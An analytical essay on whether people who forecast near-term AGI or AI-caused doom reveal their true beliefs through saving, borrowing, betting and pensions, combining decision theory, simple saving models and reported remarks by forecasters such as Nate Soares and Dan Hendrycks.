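# Inferring the sincerity of AGI forecasts from forecasters' personal finances

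## The challenge to forecasters who expect AGI soon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Forecasters with short timelines think that AGI will probably arrive within about ten years. Some of them also see a sizeable chance of doom, meaning human extinction or an equally final catastrophe caused by AI. Sceptics often respond by asking whether the forecaster still pays into a pension, what shares they own, and whether they would take a bet. These sceptics assume that what people do with their money shows their beliefs better than what they say.

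Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has written about hearing a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI making humanity extinct in about ten years. Afterwards, Bloom asked him whether he saved for his children's education or for retirement. The professor avoided the questions. Bloom granted that the matter was none of his business, but guessed that the professor could see where the questions were going and didn't want to admit that his views had no effect on how he lived.

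The professor's 99% is a stated probability, which a forecaster gives in words or numbers without staking anything on it. Bloom wanted to know the professor's revealed belief, which is the probability his choices imply under certain assumptions about his wants and means. To infer a probability from someone's pension statement, we must assume something about how much they care about old age, whom they support and what they could borrow.

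Retirement saving is a natural place to look because it can show whether a forecast affects someone's plans. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, the writer admits how easy it is to treat the well-known books on AI risk as intellectual exercises, separate from everything else one believes. A friend of the writer put the danger at 10%, a rough estimate drawn partly from conversations with AI researchers. When the friend mentioned that he was considering not saving for retirement, the estimate became frightening and the writer's stomach turned.

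Most well-known estimates are far below 99%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Bloom's question has less force for these forecasters than for the professor, who gives himself a 1% chance of being alive to spend his savings after the decade is out. A forecaster at 10% has a 90% chance, and so has most of the usual reasons to keep a pension.

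### The argument in steps

Bloom asked a question and left the argument implicit. Written out, it goes like this:

1. A person who sincerely holds a belief acts on it when the stakes are large.
2. The belief that AGI will arrive soon, or that it will soon be fatal, calls for unusual financial behaviour.
3. This forecaster's financial behaviour is normal.
4. So the forecaster does not hold the belief, or does not hold it to the degree stated.

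Sincerity here means believing what one says, whether or not it is true. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone defending the forecaster has to reject at least one of them.

In *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy applies the same reasoning to the Mayan calendar doomsday prediction. An Ipsos poll taken in May 2012 found that one person in seven around the world believed the end was near, and 8% named that December as the date. Yet Levy observes that few of them seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them, and he concludes that they weren't really believers. That seems right for most of them, but people can answer a pollster in a few seconds with very little thought, so it isn't surprising when their answers don't match their convictions. It is harder to draw the same conclusion about a researcher who has defended a forecast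 in public for years.

Premise 3 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Bloom never learned what the professor did with his money. He inferred that the professor's finances were ordinary because the professor refused to discuss them, but many people with nothing to hide would refuse to discuss their savings with someone they had just met at a festival.

### Four versions of the test

Premise 2 doesn't specify the unusual behaviour, and the challengers disagree about what it should be. In Bloom's version, which is the simplest, the forecasters would stop saving. That requires no skill in finance and no willing counterparty.

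Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put forward a more technical version of this challenge in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that people would save less and borrow more if they expected AGI soon, which would raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). But the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Either the market is right that AGI is not close, or it is wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. They invite readers who think the market is wrong to bet that rates will rise or to borrow while rates are low.

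The bet works because bond prices fall when interest rates rise. The essay estimates that a rise of three percentage points would wipe out about 60% of the value of a fund of long-dated inflation-linked government bonds. Someone with a short position, a holding that gains when an asset's price falls, would profit from that loss. The essay puts the money at stake across the whole market for US government debt at roughly $1 trillion. It addresses the offer to people who are truly convinced of short timelines and don't hold "merely a belief in a belief". It also notes that at least one AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, has written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

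They also acknowledge that the trade could fail. Rates might fall before they rise, forcing the trader out too early, or a fatal AGI might arrive overnight, before the market can correct itself. They add that anyone who declines the bet for the second reason needs to believe both that AGI will arrive very abruptly and that markets are poor at anticipating events.

Borrowing avoids the problem of the overnight catastrophe because the borrower has the money from the start. In an extreme example from Chow and colleagues, you see a 50% chance of human extinction next year and otherwise expect your income to stay the same. If you borrow $10 at a real rate of zero, you expect to repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that you won't be alive to repay the loan. The loan stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when a 50% chance of repaying $20 makes your expected repayment equal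 to the $10 you borrowed. More generally, if *p* is the chance of extinction within the year, the break-even rate on a one-year loan is *p*/(1 − *p*).

Under that formula, the strength of the challenge depends heavily on the forecaster's probability. If the professor's 99% is spread evenly over ten years, his annual hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before, is about 37%. His break-even rate is then around 58%, so by this calculation he ought to accept almost any loan a bank would offer him. If 10% is spread over a decade in the same way, the annual hazard and the break-even rate are both about 1%, and most households can't borrow that cheaply. On extinction risk alone, then, an absence of debt casts doubt on the professor's sincerity but is close to uninformative about someone at 10%.

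Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wants to see people who worry about AI short the stock market, because he thinks shorts "reveal your true soul". In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends put options, which pay when a price falls far enough, and claims that few if any of these people buy them, though he gives no count. He won't accept a list of someone's shares as a substitute. Shares tend to earn a normal return even for an owner who is completely wrong about AI, so owning them costs an insincere forecaster nothing.

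Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, asks for a bet. He has one running with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which Caplan paid first. Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* repeats a chatbot's suggestion that people who would rather not bet money could stake their reputation and time instead. Public forecasters already do this to some extent, but those who predict doom could not get credit for being right, since nobody would be left to give it.

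These tests can conflict. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), reprinted from the blog Model Thinking, lists shorting the market, buying AI shares, spending more now and ending retirement contributions as proposed signs of sincerity. A forecaster whose portfolio is full of chipmakers passes the second test and fails the first. A sceptic who chooses the test after seeing the portfolio will nearly always find one the forecaster fails, so the test has to be fixed in advance and fit what the forecaster predicts.

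### Which forecast is on trial

People tend to bundle several predictions together here. *Varieties of doom* argues that asking for someone's "p(doom)", their probability of doom, has become a quick check on whether they take the risk seriously at all, and that this lumps different outcomes together. "AGI soon", "AGI soon and beneficial" and "AGI soon and fatal" are also separate forecasts, and a person acting on each would do different things with their money.

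Taken alone, "AGI soon" has no clear implication for saving, because it leaves open what happens next. A worker who expects AGI to replace her wages but leave her property intact has a reason to save more. Chow and colleagues allow for something close to this: if people expected only a small elite to grow rich, everyone else might well go on saving. (They doubt that this would keep interest rates low, because the elite's own wish to spend early would dominate the market.)

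Someone who expects a beneficial AGI, with gains widely shared, should save less, because going without now would add little to the enormous wealth they expect later. But that person has no obvious reason to short the stock market. Matthew Yglesias, author of the newsletter Slow Boring, reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, the chipmaker, and some of them recommend options that pay off if the whole market rises steeply. However, Chow and colleagues point out that the higher interest rates that come with fast growth could pull share prices down.

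People who expect a fatal AGI also have a reason to save less and to borrow. They have a reason to go short only if prices would fall while there is still time to spend the winnings, which Cowen thinks would happen in many of the bad scenarios.

Many forecasters think AI could turn out either very well or very badly. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a smaller, serious chance that it kills everyone. A short position would lose money if the economy boomed and would be pointless if everyone died. This argument has some force against Cowen but none against Bloom, because by Chow and colleagues' reasoning, both outcomes are reasons to save less.

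### What a failed test would show

If a forecaster fails a well-chosen test, critics draw at least three conclusions: that the forecaster is lying, that the forecaster believes the forecast less strongly than stated, or that the forecast is false. They often move from one conclusion to another without saying so.

Critics who accuse a forecaster of lying usually allege a motive. When Hubinger published his estimate, many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios, with Anthropic weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. A forecaster who believes the forecast only weakly isn't deceiving anyone. He can repeat a number that is common among his friends and defend it in argument without ever quite absorbing it. Either forecaster could have the same ordinary pension, so a critic can't use it to tell lying from weak belief.

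A forecast can be true even if the forecaster is lying or doesn't live by it. An executive who privately thinks AI is harmless might announce a 20% chance of extinction to impress investors. He would be lying, but the chance could still be 20%, because it depends on what the machines do and how people handle them, not on what he believes. If another forecaster says 99% but lives as though the figure were 15%, we may learn something about her, but the true risk could be near either number, or near zero. Sincerity doesn't make a forecast true either. Anyone who borrowed heavily in 2012 because they thought the Mayan calendar predicted the end of the world was sincere but wrong.

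Insincerity can remove a reason for believing the forecast. A listener who accepted the 99% purely on the professor's authority should drop it on learning that he doesn't believe it himself, and if he is a real expert, his lower private estimate is itself some evidence for a lower probability. This weakens the support for the forecast but doesn't refute it. Chow and colleagues do argue from finance that short timelines are false, but their argument relies on prices set by millions of investors, not on the forecaster's own savings.

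Cowen moves between these conclusions rather quickly. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he first asks whether the worriers are short the market. Many tell him that the end will come as a complete surprise. He infers that they expect no more investors to adopt their view before then, and calls that a sign of a weak argument. He is now judging the case for doom and no longer discussing the worriers' portfolios. His 2026 post suggests that people decline to buy puts because, deep down, they "realize" that AI won't be so bad. People can only realize what is true, so by using that word he moves from a claim about their conviction to a claim about the world without arguing for it.

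### Five replies

Forecasters and their defenders have five main replies to the challenge itself.

- **Risk aversion.** People value an extra dollar less the richer they are, and so prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, which means that a forecaster can sincerely expect to win a bet and still refuse it.
- **Limited access to credit.** Banks lend little against future wages alone, so someone who would like to spend tomorrow's income today mostly cannot.
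- **Social conformity.** Emptying a pension looks strange to one's family, and stranger still to the officials and funders whom a forecaster may be trying to persuade.
- **Hedging across different futures.** A pension is a hedge, a holding that pays in the outcome in which one would otherwise be worse off, and a forecaster who might be wrong about AGI still has to live in the world where it fails to arrive.
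- **Spending on others.** A forecaster may put money and working years into reducing the danger and none into private pleasures, in which case premise 3 fails, because a critic who looks only at the pension has missed the unusual behaviour.

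## What theory says a sincere forecaster would do with money

For about a century, philosophers and economists have tried to infer how strongly people believe things from their choices. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief by the odds a person would accept. He saw little use in telling people how strongly they ought to believe something without "a purely psychological method of measuring belief" (quoted in *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief*). In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if your choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, you choose as though you had one set of probabilities and one scale of values, and always took the gamble with the highest value on average.

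Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives within ten years. If we ignore interest and risk aversion for now, a forecaster who would pay $30 for it but not $31 seems to think that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in time. This inference assumes that a dollar would be worth as much to her after AGI as it would without AGI. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, notes that Ramsey called events that meet this condition "ethically neutral", meaning that the person has no stake in whether they happen. Hardly anyone who expects AGI soon considers it ethically neutral.

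### Why bets can mislead

The mathematician Robert Aumann described a case in which the condition fails in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987 with the rest of their correspondence. Baccelli (2015) works through four versions of the case in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* A woman needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she asks a decision theorist to offer him bets on the outcome to find out what he really thinks of her chances.

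Suppose he thinks her chances are exactly even. In one version, her death would devastate him so completely that money would mean nothing to him. He wouldn't pay a cent for a ticket that pays out if she dies, so the theorist concludes that he thinks the operation can't fail. In another, he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, and his bets make survival look twice as likely as death. Both husbands satisfy all of Savage's consistency conditions, so the theorist has no way of noticing the mistake. (He would notice with a third husband, who becomes more cautious about money if he is widowed, because that man's apparent probabilities change with the size of the stakes.)

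The error can be large even when money keeps much of its value. In Tsakas's version, the husband is paralysed and may recover. His wife can pay $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference implies that she puts his chance of staying paralysed at 10%. If a dollar is worth half as much to her when he doesn't recover, it implies about 18%.

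Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas).

The same arithmetic applies to AGI. Let *p* be the forecaster's probability of AGI, and let *v* be the worth of a dollar after AGI as a multiple of its worth without AGI. She will risk *x* dollars to win *y* dollars if AGI arrives, as long as *p* × *v* × *y* is more than (1 − *p*) × *x*. So the most she will risk for each dollar of winnings is

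*v* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

Her choices between payouts in the two outcomes reveal only this number. If she thinks AGI has a 50% chance and *v* is 0.1, she will risk up to 10 cents to win a dollar if AGI arrives. Someone who thinks AGI has a 9% chance and expects money to keep its value will do the same. Bets can also make a forecaster's probability look too high. A worker who puts AGI at 9%, but would need money ten times as badly if she lost her wages to it, bets like someone who puts it at 50% and expects money to keep its value.

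If humanity goes extinct, *v* is zero, as it was for the devastated husband. A ticket that pays out after extinction is worthless however likely extinction is, so we can't infer anything about a forecaster's beliefs from their refusal to buy one.

Saving is a choice between spending now and spending later, so it gives us a different measurement from betting, and Bloom was right to ask the professor about retirement. Relative to its value if AGI were certain not to arrive, a saved dollar is worth (1 − *p*) + *p* × *v*. That comes to 0.55 for the forecaster at 50% with *v* = 0.1, and to 1 for the one at 9% with *v* = 1. Their bets look identical, but the first has much less reason to save. For doom, a saved dollar is worth 1 − *p*, so saving still depends on the forecaster's belief when bets on the outcome no longer do.

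### Getting around the problem

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derive probabilities without assuming that money is worth the same in every outcome. They combine the person's actual preferences with what the person would choose if told to assume certain probabilities. The husband's choices when told that his wife's chance is, say, 70% show how much money matters to him in each outcome, and we can then work out from his actual choices what he believes about the real operation. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this method depends on an arbitrary choice of those assumed probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer, though a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does.

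Baccelli argues that every complete solution needs more than actual choices. This is a problem for the sceptics, who look at the forecaster's finances because they don't trust what she says. To interpret her finances, they would have to ask her how much a dollar would matter to her after AGI and trust her answer.

Tsakas thinks real choices can be enough if we pick the right thing to bet on. He looks for a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is correlated with the outcome but that the person doesn't care about once she knows the outcome. For the wife, it could be whether her husband received a new drug or a placebo in a trial that assigned patients by a coin flip. Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance he got the drug at 80% if he recovered and 40% if he didn't. She knows the overall chance was 50%, and the weighted average of the two figures is 50% only if she thinks he has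 a 25% chance of recovering. So she thinks he has a 10% chance on the placebo, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial.

An experimenter could try something similar with AGI by showing a forecaster a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2035 and telling her that a coin flip decided whether it came from a panel of experts or from a random stranger. The experimenter would then offer her two bets on the source, one that counts only if AGI has arrived by 2035 and one that counts only if it hasn't. If her bets imply a 60% chance that the panel was the source if AGI arrives by then, and a 40% chance if it doesn't, then she gave AGI by 2035 a 40% chance before she saw the prediction. Tsakas's method still relies on assumptions that her choices can't confirm, including that she has no stake in the source once she knows the outcome, but these are easier to accept than the assumption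 that she has no stake in AGI. The method wouldn't work for predictions of human extinction, because nobody could collect on the bet that counts only if everyone is dead. It also doesn't help a critic who has only the forecaster's financial records, such as a pension statement.

### A rule for saving

With some assumptions about the forecaster's tastes, we can calculate how much a given chance of doom should change her saving. The calculation uses four quantities:

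- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is her impatience, the rate at which she discounts later enjoyment simply because it is later.
- *δ* is the annual hazard of doom.
- *γ* is her risk aversion. If her spending rises by 1%, an extra dollar becomes about *γ*% less valuable to her.

Suppose she moves a dollar of spending from this year to next year. She earns *r* on it, but she values next year's enjoyment less by *ρ*, and there is a chance *δ* that she won't be there to have it. If *r* is bigger than *ρ* + *δ*, waiting is worthwhile, and she should keep moving spending into the future until the extra dollars there have lost enough of their value to cancel the advantage. That happens when her planned spending grows at a rate of

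*g* = (*r* − *ρ* − *δ*)/*γ*

a year. If *ρ* + *δ* is bigger than *r*, then *g* is negative and she should plan to spend less each year.

This is the relation that Chow and colleagues use to link interest rates to growth, rearranged for one person who takes the interest rate as given. They count the chance of death as part of impatience.

Next we need the level of her spending. Her lifetime wealth is everything she owns plus the present value of her future pay. A stream of spending that starts at *C* a year and grows at *g* has a present value of *C*/(*r* − *g*), and this has to equal her lifetime wealth. So the share of lifetime wealth that she spends each year is *r* − *g*, or

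*r* − (*r* − *ρ* − *δ*)/*γ*.

If *r* = 3%, *ρ* = 1% and *γ* = 2, she spends 2.0% of her lifetime wealth a year when there is no danger. A hazard of 5% a year, or about 39% over ten years, raises that to 4.5%. If *γ* = 5 instead, the same hazard raises her spending only from 2.6% to 3.6%. The increase is always *δ*/*γ*, so the more risk-averse she is, the less she responds.

The formula assumes that the danger never goes away. Many forecasters instead think the risk will be much lower if humanity survives the next decade or so. We can model this by setting the hazard to zero after ten years, so that planned spending grows at one rate during the decade and another afterwards. The table shows the share of lifetime wealth the forecaster should spend in the first year, using the same *r* and *ρ*.

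| Chance of doom within ten years | Danger continues, *γ* = 2 | Danger continues, *γ* = 5 | Danger ends after ten years, *γ* = 2 | Danger ends after ten years, *γ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 39% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 25% | 12% | 13% | 5.7% |

Two sincere forecasters with the same probability of doom within ten years could handle money very differently, depending on whether they expect the danger to last beyond that. For example, a 30-year-old has $2 million of lifetime wealth, nearly all of it in forty years of future pay at $80,000 a year. She puts doom at 39% within ten years, and *γ* is 2. If she thinks the danger will continue indefinitely, she should spend $90,000 a year, which is more than she earns and requires a willing lender. If she thinks it will end after a decade, she should spend $50,000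 and save the other $30,000. Without any danger, she would spend $40,000. These saving figures are high because the formula ignores ordinary death, but the differences between them matter more than the levels.

### How much risk aversion excuses

Spending more now means being poorer later if the world survives, and *γ* determines how much that hurts. If a person with *γ* = 2 has to halve her spending, an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to her. With *γ* = 5, it becomes 32 times as valuable, so she will give up very little of her spending in old age, even if she is quite likely never to reach it.

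In this formula, *γ* measures both her dislike of gambles and her unwillingness to have more in some years than in others. The second trait produces the damping here, because she is choosing only when to spend. These traits don't have to go together. Someone might refuse every lottery but be happy to live well for ten years and frugally afterwards, in which case her dislike of lotteries wouldn't explain why she still pays into a pension. So the defence of a forecaster who saves normally is that she wants her standard of living to stay steady.

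The strength of the challenge also depends on *γ*. Chow and colleagues set it to 1 in their main calculation, following the economic literature. At that value, each percentage point of annual hazard raises yearly spending by one percentage point of lifetime wealth, so a 5% hazard raises our forecaster's spending from 1% to 6%. A critic who assumes *γ* = 1 will find many more people suspicious than one who assumes *γ* = 5.

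We can also calculate how much a forecaster loses by ignoring the danger. Suppose she has $5 million to spread over fifty years, with no interest, no impatience and *γ* = 2, and that all the danger falls at the end of year ten. If she ignores it, she spends $100,000 every year. The last column of the next table shows how much her spending would have to rise, in every year she lives through, to benefit her as much as switching to the best plan.

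| Chance of doom at year ten | Best yearly spending before | Best yearly spending after | Gain from planning for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $104,000 | $99,000 | 0.05% |
| 50% | $131,000 | $92,000 | 2.3% |
| 99% | $357,000 | $36,000 | 165% |

At 10%, rearranging all her finances would be worth about $46 a year to her, so she could easily be sincere and never do it. At 50%, the gain is about $2,300 a year, which is worth having, but plenty of people forgo similar sums by leaving their savings in a bad account. At 99%, leaving her finances unchanged means giving up most of what her money could do for her, and the gain from rearranging them is 53% even with *γ* = 5. Risk aversion and inertia can therefore plausibly explain why most sincere forecasters don't act, but they don't explain the behavior of Bloom's professor well.

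Forecasters also use risk aversion to explain why they turn down bets. Suppose someone thinks that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, and a sceptic offers her four to one against it. If money keeps its value, this is a very good bet for her. With a risk aversion of *γ* = 2 she should stake about 17% of her wealth, and with *γ* = 5 about 6%. More risk aversion shrinks the stake further but never to zero, because losing a small enough stake hardly affects her standard of living. So risk aversion can explain why she won't bet her house, but not why she won't bet $100. A low *v* can explain why she refuses even small bets. If a dollar after AGI is worth a tenth of a dollar without it, winning $4 is worth only 40 cents to her, so she should refuse to risk even $1 for a 50% chance of winning it.

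People can also take bets they expect to lose, as *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* points out, citing the economics blogger Noah Smith. A bet's risk depends on the rest of a person's finances, so a bet that offsets some other risk may be worth taking at poor odds. An engineer whose salary and shares would rise sharply if AGI arrived could sensibly bet against its arrival even if she expects it, and a critic who saw only the bet would infer the opposite of what she believes.

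### Four futures

Someone with short timelines usually considers several of these outcomes possible. As before, *v* is the value of a saved dollar relative to its value if AGI never arrives, but it now includes any growth in that dollar.

| Future | Worth of a saved dollar (*v*) | Effect on saving |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | 0 | Less |
| Abundance in which money hardly matters | Close to 0 | Less |
| Abundance in which capital multiplies | Above or below 1 | Usually more, if wages vanish |
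| No AGI | 1 | The ordinary reasons to save |

A higher return on capital doesn't always justify saving more, because it also makes the saver richer, and extra dollars are worth less to rich people. Suppose that each dollar of shares becomes ten and *γ* = 2. If the forecaster loses her wages to AI and her spending only doubles, each of the ten dollars is worth a quarter of what it would have been had her spending stayed the same, so *v* is 2.5. If her spending also rises tenfold, each dollar is worth a hundredth, and *v* is 0.1. A forecaster who says she is saving for a boom in capital therefore has to think that her savings will matter to her afterwards, which makes most sense if she expects to live on them.

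Now take a forecaster who gives 20% to doom, 20% to abundance in which money hardly matters (*v* = 0.1), 20% to a future in which capital multiplies and wages vanish (*v* = 2.5), and 40% to no AGI. A saved dollar is worth

0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.92

of what it would be worth if AGI were certain not to arrive. With *γ* = 2, and treating these worths as fixed, her planned spending in later life should be about 4% lower compared with today's than if she had never heard of AI. She thinks AGI is more likely than not and sees a one in five chance that it kills everyone, yet her pension should look nearly normal. It should look just like the pension of someone who sees an 8% chance of doom and expects nothing else unusual.

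This result depends almost entirely on the third future. If *v* there is 0.1 instead of 2.5, the total drops to 0.44, and her later spending should be about a third lower than today's. A critic can't tell from her stated probabilities which of these two values of *v* applies to her.

The hedging reply holds up fairly well here. In the example, the future without AGI provides 0.4 of the total of 0.92. Her list may also include survivable disasters. Chow and colleagues note that economists expect people to save more when they fear a disaster that destroys wealth but leaves people alive, because they want something to fall back on. Someone who expects AI to wreck the economy without killing anyone should, if anything, have a larger pension than her neighbours.

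### A model in which expecting AI raises saving

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives the most developed argument that people who expect AI should save more. In his model, on the day AI arrives, it permanently raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year and replaces all human labour. The wages that workers used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and households that are richer on that day get control of more of it. In his main case, AI labour is divided in proportion to wealth, so a household with 10% more wealth gets 10% more AI labour.

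This gives each household a reason to own capital beyond the usual return. An extra dollar also buys a bigger share of all future wages, which make up 64% of output in the model. Maresca calls the value of this extra share a strategic premium. It increases with the chance that AI arrives soon and disappears once AI arrives, because the shares are then fixed.

With this premium, households initially save around 80% of output. Without it, they draw down their capital for the first five to twelve years because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca describes the high saving as a form of prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves to get ahead of the others, but because they all do so, nobody gets ahead and they all consume less in the meantime.

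Maresca's results depend on strong assumptions. All households have the same starting wealth, a risk aversion of 1 and the same beliefs about when AI will come, which he bases on forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. He also assumes that there is no chance of extinction and that total labour is fixed, so households compete for AI labour and cannot produce more of it. He calls the saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects that limits on borrowing, differing beliefs and gradual automation would moderate them.

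No household will save 80% of its income because of this argument, but the direction of the effect shows that a person who expects AGI within a few years can have a coherent reason to save more than her neighbours. They don't need to agree with her, because under Maresca's rule her share depends on how her wealth compares with theirs. If they ignore AI and save as usual, her extra saving gets her a larger share.

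This defence works only if the forecaster thinks wealth will decide who controls AI labour. The extra reason to save would vanish if a government gave every household an AI worker to replace its lost wages, which is one way Maresca describes the case without competition. The forecaster must also own productive capital. In the model, holding bonds doesn't earn a household any AI labour, so the defence covers a pension invested in shares much better than one invested in government debt. A sizeable chance of doom also weakens the defence, because a household that dies can't benefit from its savings.

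The forecaster also can't use the model to answer Chow and colleagues' argument about interest rates. In the model, competition for AI labour raises the one-year rate to 9.9% using Cotra's forecast and 16.3% using Metaculus's, compared with about 3% without competition. The thirty-year rate also rises, to more than 12% in both cases. Households save heavily, but borrowers have to compensate them for the AI labour they would give up by lending their money instead of buying capital. So the forecaster can defend her own pension with Maresca's model, but she still has to explain why everyone else's beliefs leave real interest rates so low.

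### "I plan for the futures in which money matters"

Some forecasters reason that their pension won't matter if everyone dies, and won't matter much if AGI makes everyone rich, so they plan as though neither will happen.

This is a good answer to questions about how to invest money already set aside as savings. Suppose a forecaster is choosing between two funds that would both be worthless to her after doom. The chance of doom reduces the value of each by the same proportion, so it can't affect which one is better. The same goes for insurance and for any other choice between payouts that all arrive later.

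Leaving doom out of the calculation is a bad way to decide how much to save, because it ignores the futures in which saving turns out to be a mistake. The money could be spent now, when it is useful in every future, including those that end in ten years. A person who skips holidays to save for 2060 and dies in 2036 has missed the holidays and never uses the savings.

The size of this error depends on the probability. In the $5 million example, a forecaster who puts it at 10% gives up 0.05% of her spending by planning only for survival, so the shortcut is reasonable for her. It is also reasonable for someone who already has everything she wants to buy this year, or who cares mostly about never being poor. For the professor at 99%, planning only for survival means basing his whole plan on a 1% chance.

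If this answer is applied without limits, someone at 99% saves exactly as much as someone at 0%, so her saving isn't evidence for or against her sincerity. A forecaster who gives this answer when critics ask about her pension shouldn't then cite another investment as proof of her sincerity, unless she can explain why it pays off in a future where she would want the money.

We can test whether a forecaster really plans this way by first asking her in which futures she thinks money will matter, then checking whether her portfolio fits her answer. If she says only those without AGI, she should own assets that do well without AGI, and a portfolio full of chipmakers would be hard to explain. If she says capital will be very valuable after AGI, she should be saving heavily and investing in shares.

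### Which forecasts ordinary saving counts against

Ordinary saving is strong evidence against a sincere belief that doom is nearly certain within ten years. Even if the danger ends with the decade and *γ* is 5, someone who is 99% sure of doom should spend more than twice as much of her lifetime wealth each year as someone who sees no danger. Ordinary saving is equally strong evidence against a sincere belief that AGI will almost certainly make money irrelevant by then, because a dollar saved for a time when money is useless is also wasted. If the forecaster in the $5 million example gives either outcome a 90% probability and *γ* is 2, she should spend about $221,000 a year for ten years and $70,000 a year afterwards. Ignoring her own forecast would be as bad for her as passing up a 36% rise in spending. Continued voluntary pension payments by someone with such a view need a special explanation,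 such as children she expects to support if she turns out to be wrong.

If a forecaster's stated probability is 50%, ordinary saving is weak evidence that she is insincere, and weaker still if she is very unwilling to let her standard of living vary. At 10%, it is hardly evidence at all. Ordinary saving also doesn't count against someone who only says she expects AGI soon, until she has said what she thinks money will be worth afterwards.

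## What forecasters say about their own saving

A few forecasters have answered the question that Bloom's professor avoided. The best known is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. Wong (2025) reported in the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Soares doesn't save for retirement. Soares explained, "I just don't expect the world to be around."

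Soares said much the same on a podcast in October 2026. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he still has a 401(k) (the usual American workplace pension account) from his time at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years. He also said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity doesn't have another decade.

Soares's Google account, which made the headlines, is very weak evidence of his sincerity. He left Google in 2014, and people who leave an American employer generally can't keep paying into its 401(k). His broader statement that he doesn't save for retirement is more informative. Mint's *'I don't save for retirement now'* adds that he stopped around a decade ago because he doubted he would live to need the money. He therefore made the decision about ten years before the forecast that reporters now quote with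 it. He may already have been pessimistic enough to stop, or he may have stopped partly for other reasons when he changed jobs.

We can compare Soares's behaviour with the saving rule from the last section. Someone who sees a 50% chance of doom in each decade has a one in eight chance of reaching a retirement thirty years away. With *γ* = 2, the ratio of their planned retirement spending to their spending today should be about 65% lower than if there were no danger, or about 29% lower if the danger ends after the first decade. So at exactly 50%, a sincere forecaster would still want some pension, though the account Soares left at Google may be enough. His "more than 50%" could also mean a much higher number.

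Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has given two reasons for not saving in a pension. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that he wasn't paying into his 401(k) because he wanted access to his money if AI led to a war or another disaster. That is a reason to save somewhere other than a pension. In 2025 he told Wong that he expected full automation by the time he could draw on any retirement funds, "if we're around".

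Neither reason requires Hendrycks to think that extinction is likely. But Tangermann, retelling the story for the website Futurism in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, described him as expecting humanity to be gone by his retirement. A critic who relied on that version would test him against a forecast he hadn't made.

### Less famous forecasters

Marketplace also interviewed Sharon Korinek, a former finance professional whose husband, Anton, is a University of Virginia economist who studies AI. She described herself as frugal, but said they were taking an extra, very expensive holiday that year. They weren't saving for college for their children, then aged 8 and 6, because they expected AI to be smarter than most people by the time the children were old enough to go. The holiday is better evidence than a low savings balance would be, because it was a change from how she normally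 behaved.

People who worry about AI also discuss their saving online, and their approaches vary widely. One writer recalled a party in London in the summer of 2022, where a researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The writer began to wonder about paying less into a pension too. Some readers replied that they were still contributing to theirs. One suggested that people working to prevent global catastrophes could think of their pensions as a performance bonus.

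An Australian reader came to regret all past pension contributions after a week of AI announcements in early 2024. The reader's median forecast had moved somewhat, but the bigger change was that very late dates for AGI no longer seemed plausible. The probability of those late dates is the right thing to consider when deciding whether to save for a distant retirement. Two people who agree that AGI will most likely come in 2035 can still need very different pensions if one sees a 30% chance that it won't arrive before 2060 and the other sees a 3% chance.

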